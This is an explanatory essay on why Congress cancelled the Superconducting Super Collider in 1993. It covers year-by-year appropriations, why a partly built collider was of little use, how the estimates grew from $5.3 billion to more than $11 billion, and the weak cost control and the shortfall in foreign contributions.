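# The Superconducting Super Collider cancellation and the year-by-year funding of indivisible projects

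## What the collider was and how Congress paid for it

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the United States began building about 30 miles south of Dallas, Texas. Congress voted to terminate it in October 1993, when about $2 billion had been spent and roughly a fifth of the project was complete. The General Accounting Office (GAO 1994), which audits federal programs for Congress, attributed the vote to rising costs, repeated reports of management trouble and concern about the federal deficit.

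That list leaves out how the collider was funded. The collider was an indivisible project, meaning one that yields little or none of its intended benefit until it is complete or nearly so, and Congress paid for it one year at a time. How much this arrangement contributed to the cancellation is hard to determine, and the answer depends on facts about the machine and about what Congress voted on each year.

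### The machine

A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions around a ring and steers them into one another. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and more energetic beams can produce heavier ones. Physicists measure this energy in electron volts. One electron volt is the energy an electron gains crossing a potential difference of one volt, and a TeV is a trillion electron volts. The Super Collider would have accelerated the protons in each beam to 20 TeV, for a total of 40 TeV in a head-on collision.

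The Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request* describes the design in full. Two rings of magnets, one above the other, would have shared a tunnel 54 miles (87 kilometers) around. The rings had to be that large because a magnet of a given strength can bend a fast proton's path only so sharply. About 8,500 dipole magnets would have bent the beams, and nearly 2,000 quadrupole magnets would have focused them. All the magnets would have been superconducting, so they needed a large refrigeration system. They were by far the most expensive technical part of the machine.

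Before protons could enter the main ring, a linear accelerator would have taken them to 600 million electron volts, and three booster rings of increasing size would have raised them to 11 billion, then 200 billion, then 2 trillion. The main ring would then have increased their energy tenfold. In normal running, operators would have spent about seventy minutes filling the rings and twenty-five minutes accelerating the beams, then let them collide for about a day before starting again. The design had four collision points. Two large general-purpose detectors, SDC and GEM, would have recorded the particles produced by the collisions.

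The Department wanted the collider for basic physics research. It planned to search for new quarks and leptons, the known building blocks of matter, up to masses about 40 times the existing limit, and to find out what gives particles mass. It told Congress that no other facility, existing or planned, could reach the energies this required. It expected the finished laboratory to cost $317 million a year to run, in 1991 dollars, so the annual funding requests would have continued after construction.

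### How a federal project gets its money

The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending. Congress began to enact the laws behind the modern budget process in 1921, according to GAO's *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). An authorization is a law that sets up a program or permits an agency to run one, sometimes with a ceiling on cost, but supplies no money. An appropriation is a law that gives the agency authority to spend, normally for one fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

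The collider was authorized only in general terms. From the Department of Energy's *FY 1990 Congressional Budget Request* onward, officials cited as their authority the 1977 act that had created the Department. That act set no total cost or finishing date for a collider. In practice, Congress decided through the yearly appropriation whether the project would continue.

Each year's decision passed through the same steps:

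1. The President sends Congress a budget request, usually early in the calendar year.
2. A subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee drafts a bill. The collider's money sat in the Energy and Water Development bill, alongside the Department's other programs.
3. The full committee and then the whole House vote, and a member may move on the floor to strike a single project.
4. The Senate goes through its own committee and floor votes and usually arrives at different numbers.
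5. A conference committee of members from both chambers settles the differences.
6. Both chambers vote on the compromise, and the President signs or vetoes it.

The committees also write reports with instructions on how to use the money. The instructions lack the force of law, but agencies generally follow them, according to *Senate DOE Appropriations Report Language* (American Institute of Physics newsletter, 1993).

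In the fiscal 1990 budget, for example, President Bush asked for $250 million. The House approved $200 million and the Senate $225 million, and the conference committee accepted the Senate's figure with almost no debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Panel Approves $225 Million for Superconducting Super Collider*. General reductions across many programs then lowered the amount to $218.6 million.

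An appropriation lets an agency sign contracts, but the agency may not incur the costs of the work until a later year. For fiscal 1992 the collider's construction account held $457.5 million, including money from Texas. The Department of Energy committed all of it to contracts and other obligations but recorded only $334.7 million in costs by the end of the year.

### Full and incremental funding

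Congress can fund the full cost of a project at the start or fund it in parts. *Full Funding* (2005), an entry in GAO's budget glossary, defines the first practice as providing the resources "to cover the total estimated cost of a program or project" when the government undertakes it, even if the agency will not commit the money for years. The typical cases are capital assets such as Navy ships and federal office buildings. *Incremental Funding* (2005), also from GAO, defines the second as providing only part of the estimated cost, based on what the agency expects to commit within the fiscal year.

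Congress funded the collider incrementally. The Department of Energy's *FY 1993 Congressional Budget Request* put the federal share of construction at $3.79 billion. Congress had appropriated about $544 million of that in earlier years, the Department was requesting another $470 million, and it listed the remaining $2.77 billion as an "unappropriated balance". Nearly three-quarters of the federal construction money therefore depended on votes by future Congresses. As early as its fiscal 1990 request, the Department had warned that its yearly projections assumed appropriations on the schedule shown and might need revision if Congress departed from it.

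The difference matters most when support weakens. To stop a fully funded project, Congress has to pass a law taking back money the agency already holds, whereas it can stop an incrementally funded one just by not providing the next installment.

### Who else was involved

The Department of Energy owned the project and requested its funding. It hired Universities Research Association, a university consortium that already ran the Fermilab accelerator laboratory near Chicago, to build and operate the new laboratory. The consortium contracted with General Dynamics and Westinghouse to develop the main dipole magnets, with Babcock & Wilcox to develop the quadrupole magnets, and with a team of Parsons Brinckerhoff and Morrison Knudsen to handle the design and construction of the tunnel and buildings.

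Texas, which won the site, bought the land and agreed to contribute $1 billion. The Department of Energy wanted non-federal partners to cover up to a third of the total cost, and its fiscal 1993 request tentatively included $2.6 billion from them. Texas's contribution left $1.6 billion, which the Department hoped would come from foreign governments. Delegations had visited Japan, Korea, Western Europe, Canada and the former Soviet states, but the only foreign commitment the Department could report was $50 million from India.

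This also made the federal cost uncertain in a second way. Each year the Department asked Congress for only its own share, assuming that partners would supply the rest. For fiscal 1993, it assumed $100 million would come from foreign sources with which it had no firm agreements.

### From recommendation to cancellation

Physicists discussed a proton collider with 20 TeV beams at international workshops in 1978 and 1979, and the project grew out of a 1982 summer study at Snowmass, Colorado, according to a 1994 advisory panel's chronology that RootsWeb reproduces in *Super Collider*. In July 1983, a subpanel of the High-Energy Physics Advisory Panel, which advises the Department on the field, recommended that the United States build the machine. Research specific to the collider began in fiscal 1984, and a conceptual design followed in 1986.

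In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed building the collider over the next eight to nine years (Congressional Research Service, *Superconducting Super Collider*, 1987). With one appropriation a year, at least four successive Congresses would have to approve funding eight or nine times in a row. The first money on the project's own account was only $33 million, for fiscal 1988, and the Department of Energy had transferred $8 million of that from another appropriation.

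The table gives the federal money from then on, in millions of dollars. Texas's contributions came on top.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Of which construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 363 | 98.6 | 0 |
| 1990 | 250.0 | 218.6 | 129.0 |
| 1991 | 317.9 | 242.9 | 93.9 |
| 1992 | 533.7 | 483.7 | 323.8 |
| 1993 | 650.0 | 517.0 | 359.7 |
| 1994 | 640.0 | 640.0 (to close the project) | 0 |

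The appropriated figures are the ones the Department reported in the following year's request, after general reductions. Other tables differ slightly because of small later transfers. The 1992 figure, for instance, fell to $482.6 million after $1.1 million went to a small-business research program.

Congress gave the collider less than the President requested in every year of construction. From fiscal 1990 through 1993 the shortfall totaled $289 million, of which $267 million came out of the construction budget. Operating money, which paid for magnet research and laboratory staff, was barely cut. The cuts therefore fell mainly on the tunnel, the buildings and magnet production, all of which were needed before the machine could run.

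Congress refused the first request for construction money and paid only for continued research. An aide to Tom Bevill, who chaired the House subcommittee, had said of the $363 million requested for fiscal 1989 that his boss "doesn't know where the money is going to come from", as Daniel Charles reported in *Energy Dept. Faces Battle on SSC*. The Department then moved the completion date back two years, to 1998, according to The Scientist's *SSC Faces Uphill Battle for Funds*. It had not yet chosen a site. The Department named Texas its preferred location on 10 November 1988, and in January 1989 it confirmed the choice and signed the contract with Universities Research Association.

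Federal construction funding began in fiscal 1990 and then shrank. The Department of Energy's *FY 1991 Congressional Budget Request* requested $168.9 million for construction. The conference committee cut $75 million from the overall request, all of it from construction, which left $93.9 million. Texas made up for the cut by committing $149 million for the year, of which $124.6 million went into construction, more than the federal share. The department's *FY 1992 Congressional Budget Request* described the state's support as "key to maintaining the project's momentum".

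In January 1991 the Department published its baseline, the official cost, schedule and scope against which it would measure the project. The baseline put the cost at $8.249 billion including expected inflation, already well above the first estimates, and set completion for the end of fiscal 1999. A few months later the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the project had 1,100 workers and research contracts in 43 states but had not yet broken ground, and judged that it might have become almost unstoppable. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress that this was the critical year to raise construction funding. In July another Los Angeles Times report (1991) said that the House had nevertheless cut $100 million from the request. The final law restored half of the cut.

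Work on the collider sped up in 1992. The laboratory ran a string of full-length magnets with their supporting systems, six weeks ahead of schedule, and awarded tunneling contracts for about 55 percent of the ring. But the House voted that year to end the project, which survived because the Senate disagreed. On 24 September 1992 both chambers approved a compromise of $517 million, $133 million below the request. Watkins said he was disappointed and that the Department was working out how the cut would affect cost and schedule, according to AIP (1992).

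In his first budget, President Clinton requested $640 million for fiscal 1994, 23.8 percent more than the year before, according to AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993). The request came with a stretch-out, a longer schedule with lower spending in each of the following years. On 10 June 1993 the House subcommittee approved $620 million, but both supporters and critics thought the coming floor votes were uncertain, AIP reported in *Key Subcommittee Recommends $620 Million for SSC; Outlook Uncertain* (1993). Later that month the full House voted to terminate the collider. The Senate again voted to keep it, and the conference sided with the Senate, but this time the House rejected the compromise on 19 October.

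Congress still appropriated $640 million for the collider that year, the amount the President had requested, but directed that it be spent on an orderly shutdown. On 17 November 1993 the Department of Energy's project office formally told Universities Research Association that the project was over. The shutdown also needed more than one year's funding, and the Department's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* included another $180 million to continue the termination and plan future uses for what remained.

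## Why a partly built collider was worth almost nothing

A proton in the main ring would have gained a little energy on each lap. At nearly the speed of light, it would have circled the 87-kilometer ring about 3,400 times a second, or some five million times during the twenty-five minutes of acceleration. On every lap it would have passed through every magnet in its ring. Where a stretch of ring is missing, nothing bends the beam, and it runs straight into the wall. Even if crews had filled all the tunnel that existed in October 1993 with magnets, a proton would have reached the end in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

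The same limitation applies to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a smaller machine of the same type built later by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *The Quest for Understanding* (Faraggi, 2025) describes its 27 kilometers of superconducting magnets as all tuned to work together. Protons first circulated in the LHC in 2008, a magnet incident followed that year, and the first collisions came only in 2009, according to a timeline from the Dutch physics institute Nikhef (2024).

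Suppose one plots a project's benefit against the share of it completed. For a road the line climbs fairly steadily, because drivers can use the first ten miles while crews build the next ten. For a grant program it is nearly straight, since half the money supports about half the research. The collider's line stays close to zero and then jumps. If *x* is the share of the cost spent and *V* is the value of a working machine, then

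- benefit ≈ *s* when *x* is below a threshold *x\**
- benefit ≈ *V* when *x* reaches *x\**

where *s* is whatever the pieces are worth by themselves. The political scientist Paul Schulman argued more generally that some public policies achieve little until they pass a threshold of scale. How indivisible the collider really was depends on how close *x\** came to 1 and how small *s* was.

### Where the threshold lay

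Before digging began, the designers could choose the size of the ring. For protons near the speed of light, the beam energy in TeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in kilometers. The collider's dipoles were to provide 6.6 tesla, so 20 TeV required a radius of about 10 kilometers, or about 63 kilometers of bending magnets. The rest of the tunnel was to hold focusing magnets and straight sections. With the same magnets, a ring half the size would have reached about half the energy. It would still have been useless until it was complete, but Congress would have had to spend less to complete it.

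The size of the ring was settled early. According to *Development of the Conventional Facilities of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Toohig, 1994), the conceptual design of March 1986 fixed the radius of the arcs, and the Texas site proposal essentially set the footprint. A tunnel bored for a 54-mile ring is of little use to a smaller one, which curves more tightly.

A collider can run without some of the dipole magnets that steer its beam, but only at lower energy and only if the gaps are spread evenly around a complete ring. In December 1994, CERN's governing council approved the LHC in two stages, the first at two-thirds of the final 14 TeV (Evans, *LHC Status and Plans*). In that first stage, each half-cell, a repeating unit of the magnet layout, would have held two dipoles instead of three (Europhysics News, 1995). A retrospective in CERN Courier said the two-stage plan "would have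 been a terrible thing to do", and CERN never built the machine that way. The council approved a single stage in 1996.

If the Department of Energy had left out a third of the Texas ring's dipoles in the same way, and the magnet layout had allowed it, the machine would have reached about 27 TeV, still well above the LHC's energy. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) lists $2.04 billion for magnets in the 1991 baseline, out of about $6.12 billion before inflation and contingency. Leaving out those dipoles would have saved at most 11 percent of that total, and probably less, because the project would still have needed all the focusing magnets and the factory tooling. The tunnel, refrigeration and injectors would have cost nearly as much.

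The injectors look more divisible, because each was a complete accelerator. The high-energy booster would have reached 2 TeV, twice the beam energy of Fermilab's ring. But the project was building the chain from the low-energy end, and the parts nearest completion were the ones physicists could do least with. Toohig gives the state of construction when the project ended:

| Accelerator | Beam energy | State at termination |
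|---|---|---|
| Linear accelerator | 600 million electron volts | Tunnel and gallery finished except for one small room; ready for equipment |
| Low-energy booster | 11 billion | Tunnel shell about 90 percent complete |
| Medium-energy booster | 200 billion | Excavation under way |
| High-energy booster | 2 trillion | About 21 percent of the design complete |
| Main ring | 20 trillion | Part of the tunnel excavated but not fitted out |

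Under what it called a build-to-cost strategy, the Department planned to hold construction to the baseline estimate by reducing, deferring or eliminating components, mainly in the detectors. The two detectors, SDC and GEM, were together expected to cost about $1.14 billion, but the baseline had $596 million for them. Both teams proposed installing some components after the collider started up, and the Department's project director suggested postponing one detector altogether.

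Physicists could have worked with less than two full detectors, so partial spending on detectors would have had some value, though less than the budget suggested. The laboratory's advisory committee wanted two detectors so that each could check the other's discoveries. Adding the postponed SDC parts would have shut the collider for 9 to 12 months, possibly just as it reached full performance, and adding a whole detector could have shut it for two years. The Department and its contractor considered a bypass tunnel, costing roughly $50 million to $150 million, to keep the two smaller experiments running. GAO concluded that deferral would save nothing in the long run. The detector teams also feared that a postponed detector would end up being cancelled.

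Postponing one detector would have freed about $298 million of project money, or another 5 percent. As a rough estimate from these figures, the smallest version of the collider that could have done new physics would have needed about 85 percent of the planned spending, and only a fifth of the project existed.

### What was left in Texas

Crews had excavated about 14.5 miles of tunnel, more than a quarter of the ring. All but 600 feet of it was on the northern arc, where they had also dug 14 of 17 shafts. They had dug three more shafts on the southern arc. The tunnel was bare and lay in at least three separate stretches, two on the northern arc and one on the southern, and the contracts for floors, lighting, ventilation and power had not begun. Parts of the chalk were already deteriorating. The project had prepared a contract to stabilize them, but the Department decided against it to keep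 termination costs down.

The magnet laboratories and the test building were finished and in use. They were the closest the project had to a useful segment, a part worth having even if nothing more were funded. After Congress ended the project, engineers still assembled and tested a full cell of ten dipoles and two quadrupoles because other laboratories could use the results. The project also had prototype magnets and about 1,300 personal computers, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

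The Los Angeles Times (1994) put the value of the assets on the site at more than $100 million. It did not explain the valuation, which may have missed things that are hard to price, such as magnet designs. If the figure is right, the assets were worth about 5 cents for each dollar spent.

Closing the project cost several times as much. The law ending it allowed up to 90 days' pay for dismissed workers and required a plan to get the most value from what remained, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). Money left over from the previous year raised the shutdown budget from $640 million to about $735 million. According to GAO's *Federal Research*, the Department estimated in March 1994 that termination would cost $568 million, not counting the $539 million refund Texas was demanding. Congress then did not provide the additional $180 million the Department had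 requested for fiscal 1995, but GAO noted that House and Senate negotiators agreed to let the Department spend $65 million of the termination money on completing partly built facilities.

The collider's supporters in Congress hoped to mothball the site and revive it later as an international project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Costly Monument to ‘Big Science’ Difficulties*. A National Research Council committee advising Texas recommended keeping as few as 100 scientists and engineers, at $20 million to $30 million a year, because the facilities would be of little use without people who understood them. It thought there were only a few months to act. By then the laboratory had sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people. The committee rejected the idea of finishing the linear accelerator for cancer treatment or medical isotopes because it would be expensive and the site was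 far from established medical centers.

The Texas National Research Laboratory Commission's *Review of project definition studies of possible on-site uses of superconducting super* (1994) assessed further studies of nine possible uses for the site. Reviewers generally found these uses beneficial and feasible, but the proposals still needed funding. In November 1994 Texas and the Department of Energy settled the state's claims and divided the property. The Department's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* included no money for new uses of the site. By then the Department was offering its other programs most of the equipment it had held back for those uses.

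Physicists at Texas A&M University had a more ambitious plan for the magnets. *A Vision for High Energy Physics*, by Kamon, Lopez and colleagues, proposed putting a single ring of them into Fermilab's tunnel, where the machine already there would supply the protons and antiprotons. Collisions would reach 4 TeV, about twice Fermilab's energy, and physicists would use the new ring to search for supersymmetry, a proposed relation between the two basic classes of particle. Fermilab roughly estimated the capital cost at $250 million. The physicists expected the ring to be running within five years, because an idle factory in Louisiana could make the necessary 6 kilometers of magnets in a year.

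The proposal was probably too optimistic about the factory. A year earlier, GAO had found that the dipole development contract was over budget and that some tooling designs were late. Fermilab never built the new ring. Still, the proposal identified the part of the collider that could most easily have been used elsewhere, which was a magnet design and the means to manufacture it. But it required a finished tunnel, and Texas did not have one.

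### The machine and its scientific goal

The value *V* of a working collider came from the questions physicists could answer with it. One of the main questions was what gives particles mass. Theorists' leading answer involved an undiscovered particle, the Higgs boson, whose mass they did not know. The designers chose 40 TeV to cover the whole range of masses they thought possible.

CERN already had a 27-kilometer tunnel, built for an earlier collider called LEP. The tunnel's size limited the LHC's energy, so the designers had to use stronger magnets and aim for a higher luminosity, according to CERN Courier. Luminosity measures how intensely the beams collide, and the rate of any process is the luminosity multiplied by the process's cross-section, which measures how likely it is to occur. The quarks and gluons in a proton share its energy, and two of them rarely meet with a large part of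 it. More collisions produce more of these rare events, which partly makes up for less energetic beams.

Brianti and Potter (1992) wanted a luminosity of about 10³⁴ per square centimeter per second for the LHC, ten times the Super Collider's design figure. Such a high luminosity makes detection harder, because many protons collide at once and the detectors have to separate the results. Kamon and colleagues, who were arguing for a different machine, expected 60 interactions per crossing of two proton bunches at the luminosity then planned. They thought the LHC could cover about 70 percent of the range in which the Higgs might lie.

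CERN's experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs in 2012, the year the LHC raised its collision energy to 8 TeV, a fifth of the Super Collider's design energy. In 1993 nobody could have counted on the LHC finding the Higgs, since a heavier one might have been beyond its reach.

In 1993 no one could count on the LHC being built either, because CERN's member states had not yet approved it. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* says that the end of the Texas project helped to unblock the decision, because it left the LHC as the only machine of its kind in prospect. Canada, India, Japan and Russia signed agreements to take part, and the United States joined in 1997. The LHC was also a slow substitute, since the Higgs boson was discovered more than twelve years after the Super Collider's baseline completion date, although the Texas machine would almost certainly have been late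 too.

Higher luminosity could not fully make up for the LHC's lower energy, because no number of 14 TeV collisions produces a particle that needs 20 TeV to create. The Super Collider's energy would have been almost three times the LHC's (Giudice, 2011, *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider*), and no collider has since explored energies above the LHC's. Faraggi wants a new machine of 50 to 60 TeV, which he thinks could be running by the early 2040s. He expects CERN's planned 90 to 100 TeV proton collider in the early 2070s. The new particles he hopes for may not exist at those energies, but physicists cannot find out without a machine that reaches them.

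Although the collider was indivisible, another machine could achieve part of its scientific goal. CERN's LHC gave physicists an answer about the Higgs with a fifth of the energy, but they lost the chance to look for heavier particles. The LHC was indivisible too, and CERN had to complete the ring before it could learn anything from it.

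## How the price rose from $5.3 billion to more than $11 billion

A collider that was only one-fifth built was worth almost nothing, so Congress had to consider the price of a whole one. In 1987 the Department of Energy estimated that price at $5.3 billion. Testifying for GAO before a House subcommittee, Rezendes (1993) said in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* that the price had more than doubled and that nobody could yet estimate it reliably. The $5.3 billion and $11 billion figures do not cover quite the same items, and part of the increase came from the pace of funding.

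### The successive estimates

The best-known early figure, $4.4 billion, is in fiscal 1988 prices. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, puts the same plan at $5.3 billion in as-spent dollars, which count each cost in the prices of the year the government pays it. The later official totals are also in as-spent dollars, so comparing $4.4 billion with $11 billion overstates the growth by about $900 million.

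| Date | Estimate | Kind of dollars | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | Constant, fiscal 1988 | 1996 |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | As-spent | 1996 |
| January 1989 | $5.9 billion | As-spent | 1998 |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | As-spent | 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | As-spent | About the end of 2002 |

By January 1989 the estimate had risen from $5.3 billion to $5.9 billion, which the Christian Science Monitor described as a "firm" figure. The most likely cause was the two-year delay that followed when Congress refused construction money for fiscal 1989. According to Webre, the Department assumed inflation of roughly 6 percent a year for construction and slightly more than 2 percent for other costs. Two more years at those rates would have added about $550 million. The Los Angeles Times explained the $5.9 billion as the $4.4 billion estimate adjusted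 for inflation, but that doesn't account for the increase, because the $5.3 billion already included inflation.

The next increase was larger and owed more to changes in the collider's design. Physics Today reported in January 1990 that Robert Hunter, who ran the Department's Office of Energy Research until October 1989, had warned for months that proposed changes would add $2 billion to $4 billion. They included a higher injection energy, a wider opening for the beam, more magnets and bypasses around the detector halls. The first two made the collider more likely to work. Protons would have had to circle the main ring for more than an hour while operators filled it. The beam would have been at its widest then, and small errors in the magnetic field could have thrown protons out of it. The laboratory's former director, Roy Schwitters, told KIII, a Texas television station, that one extra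 centimeter of opening cost $1 billion.

Cost estimates varied while the engineers worked on the new design. Laboratory officials estimated $7.2 billion and called this the first accurate calculation for the machine they wanted, according to The Scientist's *The High Cost of Bringing Up Baby*. A 1990 subpanel of HEPAP, the High-Energy Physics Advisory Panel, recommended about $8.6 billion, another $300 million for detectors, and 6 to 12 more months to reduce risk. The Department of Energy settled on $8.25 billion and a completion date of 1999.

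Deputy Energy Secretary Henson Moore denied that this was a cost overrun. In the Los Angeles Times article *Cost of Super Collider Climbs*, he attributed the increase to scientific requirements and to a schedule that matched "more realistic funding profiles". Funding may therefore have contributed to the delay to 1999, but Moore did not say how much.

### What made up the increase

GAO started with the 1991 baseline and added $1.2 billion that the Department of Energy had left out, plus the cost of the stretch-out in President Clinton's first budget. The Department estimated that the stretch-out would add $2 billion (plus or minus 20 percent) and three years. The total is between $11.05 billion and $11.85 billion, or $5.75 billion to $6.55 billion more than in 1987.

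| Part of the increase | As-spent dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign, new estimates and the slip from 1996 to 1999 | $2.95 billion | 45 to 51 percent |
| Items left out of the baseline | $1.2 billion | 18 to 21 percent |
| The 1993 stretch-out | $1.6 to $2.4 billion | 28 to 37 percent |

The omitted items were mostly detectors ($543 million) and the cost of running the injector accelerators before the main ring was ready ($400 million). The rest was $118 million for the Department's own project office and $185 million in land, infrastructure and support from Texas. Adding these items raised GAO's total without making the collider more expensive, since someone would have had to pay for them anyway. The Department told GAO that it had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates and had disclosed examples of them in the baseline report. GAO had objected to the practice as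 early as 1986 because the omissions made it hard for Congress to judge whether it could afford a project.

The 1987 estimate had similar gaps. For example, it assumed that the Department would pay nothing for land. A fairer comparison therefore excludes the $1.2 billion from the increase, which makes the stretch-out's share 35 to 45 percent. If the $600 million added by January 1989 also came from delayed funding, delays account for roughly half of the remaining growth. Congress was not solely to blame for them, since the administration proposed the 1993 stretch-out.

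GAO expected further increases. In June 1993 the project's contractor, Universities Research Association, gave GAO documents listing possible increases of about $2 billion. Officials called the documents very preliminary and thought $600 million was more realistic, excluding the stretch-out. Savings of up to $200 million could offset part of that. About $200 million of the increase came from underestimated labor costs at the contractor. The $600 million would have come first from the baseline's contingency fund, so it would not necessarily have raised the total. In May 1992, before the stretch-out, the Cato Institute, a think tank that wanted the project ended, had already cited unnamed experts who put the price at nearly $12 billion.

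### Cost control

The consortium's January 1989 contract required it to run a cost and schedule control system. Such a system compares the work done with both the plan and the money spent. In an example from GAO, a contractor plans to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million, but digs 7,000 feet and spends $8 million. Those 7,000 feet were budgeted at $7 million, so the contractor is $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget. With several months of such figures for every task, managers can estimate the total cost of the project.

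The consortium at first gave the system low priority. It began training its managers to use it in May 1992 and produced the first monthly report that December. When it sent a complete report to the Department in January 1993, it warned that the numbers were inaccurate and should not be used for analysis. They were inaccurate partly because divisions had charged work on magnets and accelerators to the management accounts. As a result, recorded management costs for 1991 were almost double the baseline, and the machine's direct costs looked lower than they were. GAO did not expect a usable projection before July 1993, four and a half years after the contract.

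The consortium also recorded cost increases late. In July 1991 it awarded two magnet development contracts for about $117 million more than the baseline allowed. It did not raise its estimate because it expected competition to make the magnets cheaper in full production. It began to recognize the increase only in April 1993, after its own studies had cast doubt on those savings. In October 1992 its reserve for overruns showed a surplus of $2.1 million, but the official in charge of the account had not entered $22 million of extra tunnel work that the Department had approved in July. With that entry, the reserve would have shown a deficit of almost $20 million.

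By June 1993 the deficit was $75 million, counting changes that the consortium had approved but not posted. Only the Department's contingency fund could cover it. The fund had started at $843 million, and the Department had approved the use of just $48 million. Covering the deficit would have left about $720 million, and the likely increases of $600 million would have used up most of that. More than 80 percent of the project remained, including the high-energy booster and the mass production of magnets.

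The clearest sign of rising costs was in conventional construction, meaning the tunnels and buildings. By August 1992 it was 51 percent over budget for the work done and 19 percent behind schedule. If the trend had continued, the contract would have ended about $630 million above its $1.25 billion baseline. The Department answered that the contractors had spent less than a fifth of their budgets, too little for a reliable projection, and that changes to the construction contract would hold the overrun below $60 million. It also had the consortium prepare other projections, which showed the contracts finishing within budget because they assumed that costs would rise no further.

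The Department had a point about early trends, because design and start-up work can run over budget without later work doing the same. The first five tunnel contracts totaled $31 million less than the baseline, and the consortium projected savings of $58 million on all ten, but extra shafts and cooling equipment were going to cost $56 million. The Department's project director thought that frequent meetings with managers adequately replaced the missing system. GAO could not check this because the participants kept few or no records of the meetings. The Department and the consortium had internal review staff sit in on GAO's interviews with employees despite GAO's objections, and the employees may have spoken less freely as a result.

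GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) compares the project with HERA, a German accelerator for which industry had successfully made superconducting magnets. HERA officials credited central authority over magnet decisions, clear specifications, leverage over contractors and full testing of every magnet. The Texas laboratory asked for bids before it had built or tested a current prototype, and relied on the contractor for testing. Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016) argues that the collider was beyond the management capacity of American high-energy physicists and that a smaller one would have been much more achievable. GAO's evidence fits this view, since the consortium had access to the scientific talent it needed but had to develop its accounting and management procedures while building the machine.

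Still, bad management explains little of the rise to $11 billion. Even if the full $600 million had been added to the total and had been the managers' fault, it would have made up less than a tenth of the increase since 1987. Bad management probably did more damage to trust. When GAO published its findings in early 1993, AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) predicted that opponents would cite them for the rest of the year.

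### The advantage of a low first estimate

In September 1989 Congress approved $225 million to begin construction. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) called this "just the start" of up to $5 billion in federal money. The first installment could have been the same whether the whole collider would cost $5.9 billion or $8.25 billion. A low estimate makes such a vote easier to win, and the sponsor does not have to find the missing money until later.

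By then workers were on the site, and supporters could ask Congress to consider only the cost to complete. In April 1992 GAO told Congress, in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, that as the investment grew, funding was more likely to continue even if costs rose and other countries did not help. Full funding at the start would have weakened the incentive to underestimate the cost, because a low estimate would have left the Department short of money before the machine worked.

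The timing of the estimates fits this account. Hunter warned of billions in extra costs before Congress first voted on construction. According to AIP (1993), soon after President Bush signed the bill, a top Department of Energy official insisted that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. A few months later, the Department was requesting the second year's construction money while still preparing a new estimate of the total cost.

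None of this proves that anyone set out to mislead Congress, although Schwitters did speak of "lowballing". He said the original design group had left out important parts of the project because it assumed the collider would go to Fermilab. That may have been an honest assumption, since Fermilab already had accelerators and staff. Yearly funding favors optimistic estimates over cautious ones, whatever the estimators' motives.

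Congress had a warning in Webre's study of the four large accelerators that the Department completed in the 1980s. Two came in at or near their estimates. The Energy Saver, Fermilab's first ring of superconducting magnets, cost 64 percent more than planned after adjusting for inflation, largely because research costs doubled. The cost of Tevatron I, which turned that ring into a collider, more than doubled after the Department ran into technical obstacles and switched to CERN's better method of producing antiprotons. The Department abandoned a fifth machine, Isabelle, before completing it. Webre cautioned that the sample was very small, but the machines that went over budget or failed were the ones most like the Super Collider.

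He also found that detectors could cost $200 million to $500 million more than the Department assumed, and that magnets could cost another $270 million if manufacturers did not achieve the automation it expected. These corrections gave a total of $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion in 1988 dollars. Adding the 46 percent average overrun on the four finished accelerators instead gave $6.4 billion.

The Department objected that the study relied on a few recent cases and left out several decades of timely, cost-efficient accelerator building. Webre acknowledged that superconducting magnets were now a more mature technology and that the collider's design was further advanced than its predecessors' had been when Congress authorized them. John Herrington, then Energy Secretary, disregarded the study, according to Physics Today. In 1988 prices, the 1991 baseline was between $6 billion and $6.5 billion,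 depending on the price index. The crude historical average, which took no account of the design, was closer to that baseline than either the Department's engineering estimate or Webre's corrected version of it. One close result could be luck, but it is a good reason to check a first estimate against the record of similar projects.

Webre also predicted, less accurately, that Congress would find it difficult to stop such a large project if costs got out of control. Congress cancelled the collider in 1993.

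### Money from abroad

The baseline assumed $1.7 billion from foreign governments. By the end of September 1992 the Department had agreements worth about $15 million, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). None of it was cash; India was giving components, and laboratories in Russia and China were doing work at a discount. China, for example, was making a section of the linear accelerator that the Department valued at $7.7 million. The Department was paying $3.2 million and counted the other $4.5 million as a Chinese contribution.

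The foreign total was close to the $20 million planned by that date, because the Department had scheduled most of the money for later. It needed another $100 million in commitments in fiscal 1993, $250 million in 1994 and $450 million in 1996. In January 1993 Energy Secretary Watkins told Congress that he was confident of only $400 million by 1999. He recommended that Congress provide the remaining federal cost, $5.5 billion, in fiscal 1994, so that the schedule would no longer depend on other countries. GAO warned that even $5.5 billion might not be enough.

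The $1.3 billion shortfall raised the cost to American taxpayers, though not the total cost of the collider. Congress had limited the federal share to $5.6 billion. With a total cost of $11 billion and only $1.4 billion from Texas and abroad, the federal share would have been about $9.6 billion.

Potential partners held back partly for reasons unrelated to yearly appropriations. Western European governments had committed most of their physics money to CERN. South Korea offered 240 person-years of scientific and technical support, mainly to train its own people. The Department wanted South Korea to donate magnets instead, but Korean companies wanted payment or a chance to bid for the production contract, and the talks stalled.

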